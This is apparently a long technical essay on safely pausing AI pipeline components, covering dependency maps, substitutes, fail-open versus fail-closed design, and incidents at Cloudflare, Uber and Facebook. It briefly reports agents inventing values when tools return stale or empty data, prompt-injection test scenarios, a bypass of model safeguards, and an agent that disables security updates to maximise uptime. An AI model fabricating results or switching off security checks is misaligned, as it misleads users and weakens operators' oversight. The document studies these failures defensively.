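Seyedghorban and colleagues used the procedure to measure a timing dependency. They delayed either the planner's model call or its message to the coder by one second, and ran 30 tasks five times under each condition. In the small team, the delayed call added 1.05 seconds to the whole run on average, and the delayed message added 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system in which agents with different roles discuss, write and test software, a one-second delay to one model call added 48.1 seconds on average, and the same delay to one message added 59.2 seconds.

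The medians were much lower, at 13.9 seconds for the call and 6.6 for the message, so a minority of very slow runs pulled up the averages. The message fault had the higher average but the lower median. Some of the extra time may also be unrelated to the delay, since agents rarely do a task the same way twice, and a run that happens to take 10 seconds longer looks like a tenfold effect. Engineers can check for this by running the fault-free baseline twice and measuring how much the two sets of runs differ.

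The shop's engineers could replay a day of old refund requests through a copy of the pipeline, with the payment tool disconnected from the bank. They would run it once normally and once without the fraud scores, then compare the decisions. It would be worth testing an error message, an empty value and a zero separately in place of the scores, because the decision model may react differently to each, and the results will help the engineers choose a substitute. Counting completed requests wouldn't be enough, as the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues showed.

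The tested pass can miss important dependencies. Engineers copy only the parts they know about, so an undeclared consumer won't be in the copy. The test uses old requests, so it doesn't show how fraudsters would react or how staff would respond to a different workload. The tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues cannot yet inject faults into an agent's memory, so it provides little evidence about stored state. Removing one component at a time also misses effects that appear only when two are absent. Testing all 15 pairs in the shop's six-component pipeline is manageable, but a pipeline of 30 components has 435 pairs.

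Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm, and combining simulations with data from real use. The joint agency guidance suggests chaos testing, in which engineers cause failures on purpose, and varying which other agents are present. After a successful test on the copy, the shop could announce a ten-minute stop of the real scorer at a quiet time. At the usual rate, flags would have stopped 5 frauds worth $300 in those ten minutes, so the cost is small. A team with an undeclared consumer may notice and complain. The stop almost certainly won't reveal a program that reads the scores once a week, so the shop still needs the records from the observed pass.

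### When components come from several suppliers

All three passes can find only the dependencies that the operator can see. Neumann and Singh explain that each organisation in a chain of AI services can usually see and control only the parts it manages. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the person's recent messages about late nights, and an outside service judges whether this is a crisis. If it is, the company's server passes a crisis plan to another model, which writes the reply, and someone files a formal report. The outside supplier sees only the text it receives and its own prediction, so if it pauses its service, it cannot know that a workplace report depended on that prediction. The company sees that the prediction is missing but may not know which model used to produce it.

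Neumann and Singh point out that open models solve only part of this problem. Anyone can examine their internals, but the software a hosting company puts around them may remain hidden. Agents make dependencies harder to trace because they can find and choose services while they work, so some links in the chain exist for only a single task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may create helper agents or pass work along in ways that operators can't see.

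The gap can exist inside a single company too. Reid and colleagues describe departments that automate their work separately and then find that their agents depend on one another. For example, an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with one that sets up computer accounts and another that arranges pay. Each department may have a good map of its own agents but no record of their links to other departments' agents.

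One practitioner quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted a graph of an application's direct connections, then its second-degree and third-degree ones. An operator that uses outside suppliers can usually fill in only the direct connections by itself. For the rest, it has to ask suppliers which models and services they use, how they announce changes, and whether an alias can move to a new version without notice. A supplier that plans a pause has to ask its customers what they have built on its output, because only they know. If nobody can answer, the graph should list the missing information as "unknown", as the G7 list does for missing versions.

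### The fraud scorer's map

Suppose the shop has gone through all three passes for its fraud scorer. The scorer's visible user is the decision model, but the shop also found two undeclared users. A weekly job retrains the scorer on its own past scores and the staff's verdicts. The finance team's credit-limit model reads the scorer's log every night and lowers the limits of customers with high scores in the past 30 days.

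| User | What it assumes | How long it can go without the scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision model | Every request has a score, and staff have already taken out the high ones | No time, as a new request arrives every 3.6 seconds |
| Weekly retraining job | Every request that week has a score, and one without a flag was probably honest | Until its next run, at most seven days |
| Credit-limit model | A customer with no entries in the log has asked for no refunds, and a given score always means the same risk | Until its next run, at most 24 hours |

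The declared pass found only the decision model, which appears in the pipeline's configuration. Two weeks of file-access records revealed the other two dependents. The tested pass then showed that the nightly update relies on a complete log. When engineers deleted one day of entries from a copy of the log and reran the update, some customers with high scores that day kept their old credit limits.

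The decision model has the shortest deadline, but someone is likely to notice a missing score there. After a one-day pause, the retraining job would run without an error, but with 1,440 fewer staff verdicts than the usual 10,080. If it counted unscored requests as honest, its training data would include, as good customers, 720 frauds that staff would otherwise have caught. The credit-limit model would also finish without an error, but someone who first committed fraud during the pause would leave no entry in the log and could keep a high limit after the scorer was running again.

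The deadlines for the two hidden users depend on when the pause starts. If the credit-limit model runs at midnight, pausing the scorer at 11 p.m. leaves the shop one hour to respond, while pausing it just after midnight leaves almost a full day. The map should give the time of each user's next run as well as the interval between runs, and name a person in the finance team who can postpone the update.

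## Choosing what stands in for the component

With a dependency map, the shop can decide what each user of the fraud scorer will receive during a pause. Engineers can choose from eight broad kinds of substitute and give different ones to different users.

| Substitute | What it would mean for the fraud scorer | Main attraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit "unavailable" signal | Each request carries a status showing that it has no score | Everyone downstream can tell that something is missing |
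| Last known value | Each customer keeps their most recent score | A good guess if the value changes slowly |
| Constant | Every request gets the same score, such as 0 | Downstream programs run without changes |
| Simple rule | A short program flags large refunds to new accounts | Engineers can read it, test it and predict its workload |
| Earlier version | Last month's scorer comes back | The shop has records of how it behaved |
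| Another supplier's model | A commercial fraud service scores the requests | Comes closest to the full function |
| A person | Staff judge the requests themselves | People can handle unusual cases |
| Doing without the step | Requests skip the scoring | Nothing to build or maintain |

### What the substitutes would cost the shop

Below is a comparison of an hour of normal running with an hour on three of the substitutes, assuming that the shop pays every fraud that staff don't review.

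| Source of the score | Requests flagged for staff | Frauds missed | Loss to fraud | Staff queue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud scorer (normal running) | 60 | 10 | $600 | Steady |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 40 | $2,400 | Empties |
| Fixed at 1 | 1,000 | 0 | $0 | Grows by 920 |
| Simple rule | 80 | 20 | $1,200 | Steady, with no spare capacity |

With the score fixed at 0, the shop loses $1,800 an hour more than usual, but its dashboard metrics improve. Staff clear the 120 waiting requests in an hour and a half, and every new customer gets an answer in 90 seconds.

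With the score fixed at 1, no fraud gets past staff, but after eight hours the queue has grown by 7,360 requests, or 92 hours of work. Of the people waiting, 96 percent are honest. Because the scorer is a safety check, fixing its score at 0 makes it fail open, and fixing it at 1 makes it fail closed.

The shop loses twice as much with the simple rule as with the scorer, and half as much as with a fixed score of 0. Three-quarters of the rule's flags are false alarms, compared with half of the scorer's. Reviewing them takes all of the staff's time, so a backlog would form if one person were absent. The shop should test such a rule on old requests before it needs it, and include frauds that were discovered later. Staff reviewed only the requests that the scorer flagged, so a test based on their verdicts alone would leave out any fraud that the rule catches and the scorer misses.

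A person is a natural substitute for a component that makes few decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that agents stop by default when a situation is uncertain and pass it to human reviewers. With the scorer off, however, all 1,000 requests an hour are uncertain, so following that advice literally would have the same result as fixing the score at 1. Staff can replace the scorer only if something else picks the 80 requests they review.

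Skipping the scoring step would have the same effect as a fixed 0, since every request would go straight to the decision model. Skipping a step makes more sense when it improves quality only a little. For example, if an operator pauses a reranker, the generator still gets its passages, but in a less useful order.

### What a zero did at Cloudflare

During its outage of November 18, 2025, Cloudflare used three of these substitutes, one by accident and two on purpose. According to Prince, after engineers changed some database permissions at 11:05 UTC, a query that builds the data file for the company's bot-detection model began to return duplicate entries, which pushed the file past the software's size limit. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers had the change, so some files were good and others bad. The network kept failing and recovering,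 which led engineers to suspect an attack.

The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that relays the traffic, returned errors, but the older one accidentally substituted a constant, giving every request a bot score of zero.

Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.score* reference page gives a scale from 1 to 99, where a low score means the request probably came from a bot. Elsewhere in its documentation, Cloudflare says that a score of 0 means the system did not evaluate the request, and that a 0 does not imply the request is safe or human. But a rule that blocks every score below 30, for example, also blocks a 0. Customers with such rules would therefore have turned away real visitors whose requests scored 0, while customers who didn't use the score saw no effect.

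At 13:05 the team made its first deliberate substitution, switching the data storage and login services to an older version of the proxy. The older version had the same problem, though it did less damage. At 14:24 the team stopped producing new data files and tested an old one, and by 14:30 it had sent a known good file to the whole network. Most traffic then recovered, and the remaining services were back by 17:06. An earlier version of a component is a poor substitute if it depends on the same damaged input.

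The old file worked because the signs of a bot don't change much in a few hours. But it would have become less useful with time, because attackers change their methods quickly, which is why Cloudflare normally refreshes the file every few minutes. Any last known value needs an age limit that depends on what the value describes. Yesterday's credit limits would probably serve the shop's finance team for another day. A customer's last fraud score is much less useful, because it describes a different request, and a fraudster with a new account has no earlier score.

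### Agents handle missing data better than bad data

A downstream language model might detect by itself that a value is old or doesn't make sense. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests how often this happens. Its software records an agent's run on a task, then repeats it with one tool response changed. The software replays the other recorded responses until the agent departs from its earlier path, so any difference should come from the changed response.

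They wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four faults were tool failures: a timeout, a server error, a denied permission and a renamed field. Another four degraded the data, making it out of date, contradictory, an answer to a different question, or empty with no error message. The other four were attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool's response. To pass a scenario involving a tool failure or degraded data, the agent had to handle the problem honestly, for example by reporting the error instead of inventing a value, but it didn't have to complete the task.

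Five agents built on four models passed an average of 8.6 to 10.0 out of ten scenarios for each type of tool failure, but 4.2 to 5.2 for each type of degraded data. The best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed only 29 of the 40 degraded-data scenarios. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. A timestamp on an old value is therefore not enough, and the shop would need a program that rejects values past their age limit.

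Mazumder and Lia also tried several fixes on the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B. Retrying failed calls raised the number of timeout scenarios it passed from 3 to 10, but under every fix it passed only 3 or 4 of the 10 scenarios with out-of-date data. Retries wouldn't help much in a pause either, because the component stays off. Mazumder and Lia wrote the degraded-data scenarios themselves and regard the result as a hypothesis. The models they tested are also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

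Other experiments support this. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents invented answers in up to 38 percent of runs when faults returned partial data, but mostly admitted failure after outright refusals. *SilentProbe* (2026) examines live online services that return an empty result when an agent searches with a term they don't recognise. In 94 of 192 runs, the agent ended with no results. Agents tried another search term in only 11 of those runs, and none found the data. In 41 percent of cases the user received a false negative, such as being told that no matching records exist, and in 12 percent the agent invented a figure. If the shop paused its retriever and sent an empty list in its place, the decision model could conclude that no refund rules apply.

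### Whether an "unavailable" signal only moves the problem

These results favour telling downstream components plainly that the value is missing. One objection is that this only passes the problem to them. The shop would still have to decide 1,000 refund requests an hour, and the word "unavailable" contains no information about fraud.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) gives some support to the objection. The experiment gave six models 24 tasks that each needed several tool calls, in settings such as travel booking and share trading, and introduced one fault partway through. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials with no fault.

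Agents often noticed the problem without solving it. Because agents vary from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. When a tool was missing, the rate of matching a fault-free run fell to 39.9 percent. No other fault clearly lowered the rate, including the wrong values. By this measure, an obvious failure did more harm than a hidden one. However, Kraishan compared only the final state of the simulated system, such as its files and bookings, so an agent that told the user a wrong price but changed nothing would still count as recovered.

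The objection is right that a signal can't replace a decision, but a signal lets someone make that decision in advance, provided the signal reaches a program or a person with instructions. Three details determine whether this works.

While the component is paused, the shop should put "unavailable" in a status field and leave out the score altogether. Sethi and colleagues found that models report a failure far more honestly when the tool's status field shows it. When the status was "ok", out-of-date values led to dishonest answers 18.6 percent of the time, and empty results did so 8.1 percent of the time.

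The content of the message also matters. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a program that checks each tool result against known constraints and alerts the agent when a result violates one. Agents with these alerts completed more tasks. Tests of different alerts showed that the useful part was the list of tools the agent could use to recover, and that describing the fault added little. The shop's message could be "No fraud score until 3 p.m. Use the large-refund rule." Kraishan found that a general instruction to check each tool result did not improve detection.

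Ordinary code also needs an instruction for the missing value. Many programs represent a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is greater than a threshold returns false. If the shop's code flags a request when its score is above the threshold, a missing score never triggers a flag, so marking the score as unavailable has the same effect as setting it to 0.

Language models can also help route the signal. The status line that Sethi and colleagues added to the start of the model's answers was accurate at least 99.7 percent of the time. A short program could read that line and send failed cases to a rule or to staff, so the model wouldn't have to decide what to do with them.

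### A replacement model in the right format

A substitute model can fail at once even if it takes the same input and returns the same kind of output as the original. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied 5,139 changes to open-source code that coincided with official retirements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Some new models rejected settings that the old ones accepted, such as a limit on output length, so changing the model's name in the code didn't restore the service.

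Other applications kept running but produced useless output. In a sample that two people checked by hand, about 8 percent of genuine migrations involved a silent failure. Error handlers had turned the retired model's error message into an apology, an empty result or, in one application that identified breeds, the answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

Replacing a model took a median of 6 new lines of code in applications that only sent prompts to it, and 693 in those that used a fine-tuned model (one given further training for a particular task), because that training was lost with the old model. About 3 percent of migrations were in code that already had a layer for switching between models. Those migrations needed smaller changes, but they were about as likely as others to happen only after the old model had shut down.

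Even when a replacement returns valid output, downstream code may misread it. Suppose the shop's payment program searches the decision model's reply for the word "approved". The old model always answers "approved" or "refused", but a new model might answer "not approved". The program would find "approved" in that reply and send the money.

Thresholds are just as sensitive to a change of model. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, compared small models that score, from 0 to 1, whether an assistant should offer a hint at each pause in a conversation. The hint appeared only if the score reached a threshold. The best threshold was 0.60 for one Llama model and 0.13 for the smallest Gemma model, so they recalibrate it whenever the model changes.

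Recalibration can't repair every difference. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three model families score the same research proposals. When Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, it gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed. Only the step from comment to score had failed, so the output still looked normal. All 252 replies in one check had a readable score, and the written comments were specific to each proposal.

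Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new model with about 200 calls on known examples before trusting it, and checking for three problems:

- **The scores have bunched together.** The new model can't separate good cases from bad ones, so the operator shouldn't use it.
- **The order has changed.** No adjustment of the old scores can restore it, so the operator has to score everything again with the new model.
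- **The whole scale has moved up or down.** The operator can correct this by adjusting the threshold.

In the other two families, the scores still separated good proposals from bad, but 37 and 39 percent of the top group changed. If the shop replaced its scorer and reset the threshold so that staff again received 60 requests an hour, many of those could be requests the old scorer would not have sent.

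A replacement model can also reverse decisions. Groq, a company that hosts models, recommended OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a successor to Llama 3.3 70B. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) compared the two models on 50 cases, using the same decision format. gpt-oss-120b reversed 19 of Llama's decisions, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. Random variation explains little of this, because repeating a case on the same model rarely changed its decision. But the models ran with different output length limits and reasoning settings, which may account for part of the gap.

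Some of the difference between models comes from the prompt. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, treats the model and its prompt as a pair, because a prompt that suits the old model can make a good replacement look bad. Operators should test a replacement with its own prompt, threshold and parser, and store all four as one package.

The same applies to an earlier version of a component, which has to be restored with its old prompt and threshold. Restoring an earlier version also brings back its mistakes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports the results of sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model after an update. This produced a clear net gain for only one of three updates, of 1.8 percentage points, because the old model got some requests wrong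 that the new one had answered correctly. During a pause, every request goes to the old version, so the operator gives up all the improvements made since that version.

### When the backup fails too

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, examined a pipeline in which a small model classifies each image and a larger backup model takes over if the small model's confidence is below 0.7. They degraded the images with noise, blur and simulated weather, and distinguished two ways the backup can fail to help.

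In the first test, which used images from ten categories, the large model still classified 84 percent correctly under light noise, compared with 67 percent for the small one. But the small model's confidence no longer showed which images it was getting wrong, so many of them never reached the large model. The researchers estimate that this routing failure reduced accuracy by about 19 percentage points. In the test with 100 categories, both models fell below 10 percent accuracy under severe noise, so better routing couldn't have helped.

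A third pattern appeared when the images got worse gradually. The system's answers changed less from one image to the next, which an operator could mistake for stability. But in the ten-category test, the small model was passing fewer images on (34 to 39 percent, down from 50.5 percent), and accuracy had fallen from 92 percent to between 80 and 85 percent.

The experiment used small image classifiers, so its exact figures won't apply to language models. Still, it suggests testing the backup and the switch separately. When an operator plans a pause, a person makes the switch, so the main risk is that the backup can't do the work or handle the extra load. In an unplanned failure, software has to detect the problem first, and a good backup may sit idle if it doesn't.

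### A simple backup for a complex component

The Simplex architecture lets a system safely use a complex component that nobody can prove works correctly. Lui Sha described it in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple, verified one stands ready to take over. According to Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, the combined system keeps the safety of the simple algorithm and gains the features of the complex one.

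Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs that run in separate virtual machines. One is fast but unverified, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program can rearrange the items only through a verified piece of software, which stops it from adding, changing or deleting any. When it finishes, a quick check tests whether the items are in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct.

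In many physical systems, software can't check whether a command is correct. Simplex instead checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If so, Simplex allows the command, even though it may not be the best one. Otherwise, Simplex rejects it.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses the simpler methods of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the conditions that the secondary one can handle, so that switching to it is always possible.

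A growing shop could leave that safe region without noticing. If requests rose by a fifth, the fraud scorer would flag 72 an hour, which staff could still review. During a pause, the simple rule would flag 96, and the queue would grow by 16 an hour. The shop should regularly check how many requests the rule would flag while the scorer is running.

Sha sets three conditions for the simple component. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple component, which must also run in time and work correctly despite the faults the designers assumed. For the shop, this means running the rule as a separate program that reads the order record directly, without using the scorer's log. The rule also has to finish well within the 90 seconds a normal request takes.

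The shop can't copy Simplex completely, because nobody can calculate a stable region for a refund pipeline, and the rule would still miss 20 frauds an hour. But it can verify some narrow limits, much as the sorting system does. The payment tool can refuse, for example, to refund more than the price of an order or to refund the same order twice. These limits would hold whichever model or person made the decision. Staff standing in for a model need limits too, since Sha's examples of components that nobody can verify include a patient who controls a morphine pump.

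During the pause, the shop would give each of the three users on its dependency map a different substitute. The simple rule would choose which requests go to staff, and the decision model would receive the rest with a status showing that no score exists. The retraining job would leave out requests with that status, so it wouldn't train on them as examples of honest customers. The finance team would postpone its nightly update and keep the last known credit limits. With these substitutes, fraud losses would be $600 an hour above normal, or $14,400 for a full day. The manager can compare that with the harm of leaving a faulty scorer running.

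## Pausing a component that is itself a safety check

When the fraud scorer stops, the decision model loses an input, and a status field can mark it as missing. The shop's policy checker is harder to pause safely. It tests 1,000 decisions an hour against the shop's rules, rejects 20 wrong ones and passes the other 980 unchanged. If engineers removed it and connected the decision model straight to the payment tool, no program would report an error. Each request would finish a little sooner, and the payment tool would send at most 20 more payments an hour than the usual 900 or so, a difference that would hardly show on a dashboard.

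Most of the time, a pipeline produces the same result whether a filter, monitor or reviewing model is working or missing. People also give other components more freedom because the check exists. Suppose a shop's staff used to confirm every refund above $200, and the manager dropped that rule when the policy checker arrived. Pausing the checker doesn't bring the rule back, so the shop has less protection than before it bought the checker. The dependency map should therefore list the permissions and shortcuts that people allowed because of each check, so that operators can withdraw them during a pause.

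### Failing open, failing closed and holding back some actions

One line of code can decide whether a pipeline fails open or closed when its checker is missing. If the payment tool pays unless it receives a rejection, it pays everything, so the pipeline fails open. If it pays only when it receives a pass, it pays nothing, so the pipeline fails closed. Engineers can make this choice without noticing, for example by writing an error handler that ignores a timeout and carries on.

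Stored permissions can also make a pipeline fail open. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that keeps relying on cached authorisations after an attacker takes over a connected scheduling tool. The attacker reaches account functions that should have required a new check each time, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the shop's checker stored its verdicts to reuse in similar cases, old approvals could keep authorising payments after the checker had stopped.

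A program that checks only for errors can mistake a refusal for an answer. When a safety classifier on one of Anthropic's newer models declines a request, the developer's program receives a normal response, with a field giving "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows that the content may be empty. The shop's payment tool should therefore require an explicit, recent pass for the exact payment it is about to make.

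Operators can choose a middle option between failing open and failing closed by holding only the irreversible actions. The shop can correct a mistaken refusal later, but money it has sent is hard to recover. It can also afford to lose some small payments, so it might release refunds under $25 and hold the rest.

| While the policy checker is off | Decisions released per hour | Wrong decisions released per hour | Decisions held per hour |
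| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fail open | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Fail closed | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Release only payments under $25 | 600 | 4 | 400 |

With the limit, the shop loses less than $100 an hour on the four wrong payments. The held decisions also need checking most, since 4 percent of them are wrong, compared with 0.7 percent of the small payments.

But staff can review only 80 decisions an hour, and the fraud scorer's flags already take up 60 of those. With another 400 decisions held each hour, the queue grows by 380 an hour. About 100 of the held decisions are refusals, which the shop could send now and correct later, but the remaining 300 would still be far too many to review.

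The limit is therefore only a temporary measure. After two hours, 760 customers are waiting, none for longer than the two-hour average for flagged customers. After a day, 9,120 are waiting. If the checker comes back soon, it can test the waiting decisions. The limit also becomes less safe with time, because a fraudster who learns of it can claim many refunds of $24. The shop would need to cap the number of small refunds per customer as well.

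### The Uber test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, came with a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes automatically for pedestrians, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two reasons for the arrangement. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each could have misinterpreted the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both tried to brake.

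Uber relied on its own software and a human operator instead. The software could brake, but when it detected an emergency that required hard braking, it neither braked nor alerted the operator for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If, after that second, braking within its limit of about 0.7 g could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

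The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, waited one second, and sounded the alert with 0.2 seconds left. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

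Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. If Volvo's own system had been on, it would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy. In those tests, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

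The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities. The software and the operator were meant to cover the same danger as Volvo's system, but the one-second delay was tolerable only if the operator was watching, and people who supervise a system that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention. Uber had video of its operators but rarely reviewed it. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, so a long record of uneventful trips was poor evidence that the replacement was good enough.

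When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also phased out the delay, let the software brake to lessen an impact, and put a second operator back in the car. The radar conflict could have been fixed earlier, so operators who want to pause a check because it interferes with another component should first find out how hard it would be to remove the interference.

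### Facebook's ranking fault

A fault in Facebook's News Feed had much the same effect as switching off a safety check. The feed ranks posts by algorithm, and a demotion step is supposed to push down those that outside fact-checkers have found to be false, along with other harmful content. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed but couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

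The public learned of the fault on March 31, when a news site obtained an internal report. According to The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, the feed had distributed posts it should have suppressed and raised their views by as much as 30 percent worldwide. The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks". Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* adds that the feed failed to properly demote nudity, violence and Russian state media.

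Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave a much smaller estimate of the harm. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, coinciding with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the fault affected very few views because most posts are never eligible for demotion. According to TechHQ, he also said that other demotions, fact-checking labels and removals had kept working.

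Both accounts could be accurate. The figure of one half probably includes all the views the fault could have affected, while Meta counted only those it changed. The 30 percent is an increase in views of the bad posts, and nobody outside Meta can turn it into a number of people without knowing how many views those posts normally get.

During the fault, the feed kept loading and people kept scrolling. Engineers noticed the problem because the misinformation that the step was meant to limit was spreading. The shop could similarly have staff check a random sample of released payments while the policy checker is off.

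According to Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), the bug dated from 2019, more than two years before anyone noticed its effects. A check can therefore be faulty long before it causes visible harm. If the shop plans to rely on the payment tool's own limits during a pause, engineers should first send the tool some payments it ought to refuse, such as a second refund for the same order.

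### Handing requests to a weaker model

The classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5 send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. At the launch on June 9, 2026, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. Switches happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and Anthropic told users each time. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

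The design works because much of the danger comes from Fable 5's unusual abilities. Opus 4.8 gives a malicious user less help and has its own safeguards. When a classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, the user usually still gets a useful answer.

The main drawback for users is false alarms. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin". At launch, the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research. A classifier added in June, after researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, blocks that technique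 more than 99 percent of the time. It also causes more false alarms in routine coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that after a hand-over, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. Files, search results and stored memories can also trigger it, so a user may be switched away from Fable 5 because of text they never typed. In some categories, users pay for both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer.

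It is also harder to know what Fable 5 can do in practice. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that a test with the classifiers off measures a model the public can't use, while a test with them on may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them.

When a developer uses Fable 5 as a component through Anthropic's API, a flagged request ends in a refusal by default, because requests switch models only if the developer asks for it. Even with switching on, if the substitute model is overloaded, the refusal stands and the system fails closed. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity on the substitute. The response names the model that answered, and downstream programs should record that name so that they can apply the right threshold.

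One of the launch safeguards gave no such notice. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective at helping with requests about developing advanced language models. Fable 5 would not hand these requests over to another model, and the user wouldn't be able to tell that its help was limited. In a pipeline, this would be an intentional silent failure, because the next component would receive a weaker answer with no sign that anything had changed. Anthropic's later help page lists a narrow set of these requests among those that switch models visibly.

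When the shop pauses its policy checker, it could hand the checker's work to a short program that approves only the simplest refunds, such as an unopened item returned on time. Such a program has fewer ways to break the rules than a language model does. Requests that the program couldn't decide would wait until the checker is running again.

### Should a missing check stop everything?

The usual argument for failing closed by default is that the shop can send a held payment later but can't easily recover one it has sent. Failing closed is also much easier to notice. If the policy checker crashed at night and the pipeline failed closed, customers would complain by morning. If it failed open, the shop might not find any wrong payments until someone checked the accounts.

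Anthropic adds that a strict check can let people use a system sooner. It started with a very broad biology classifier because misuse could be catastrophic, and says waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

Critics of this default reply that people will be tempted to switch off a check that stops too much. The Uber case partly supports this, since the company delayed its own emergency braking for fear of false alarms. The shop's manager would face similar pressure. With 1,000 more customers waiting every hour, someone would soon suggest connecting the decision model straight to the payment tool. That would make the shop fail open after all, probably without the $25 limit. An AI agent might take a similar shortcut. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to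 avoid restarts.

Neither example shows how often people bypass checks that fail closed. Users of Fable 5 can't turn off its classifiers. They can turn off the automatic switch to another model, but then a flagged request pauses the conversation. Some may still take their work to another company's model, where Anthropic's check doesn't apply.

The objection is strongest when a pipeline stays fully closed for hours. The shop can avoid most of the problem by failing closed at first, while nobody knows what has gone wrong, and then moving to the $25 limit within minutes. Engineers have to build and test that limit before the pause. Otherwise, the quickest way to get customers their money will be to remove the check.

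Some checks should fail open because stopping is dangerous. Electronic locks on fire exits, for example, should release when the power fails, even though anyone can then walk in. Other checks should fail open because they guard against errors so small that holding up customers would do more harm than the errors. The policy checker guards against both small and large errors, so one default for all 1,000 decisions would be wrong for many of them.

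## Keeping the rest of the pipeline from overloading

When the shop holds refunds for review, the staff queue grows over hours, but software can overload within minutes. Components that called the paused one may repeat their calls, wait for replies that never come, or send the work elsewhere, which adds load to the components still running. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, names overload as the most common cause of cascading failures and lists planned maintenance among the triggers.

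### How retries multiply

Most programs retry a failed call, which works well if the fault is brief. Suppose a web page calls a server, the server calls a second program, and that program queries a database. If the database fails and each of the three callers makes up to four attempts, one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries.

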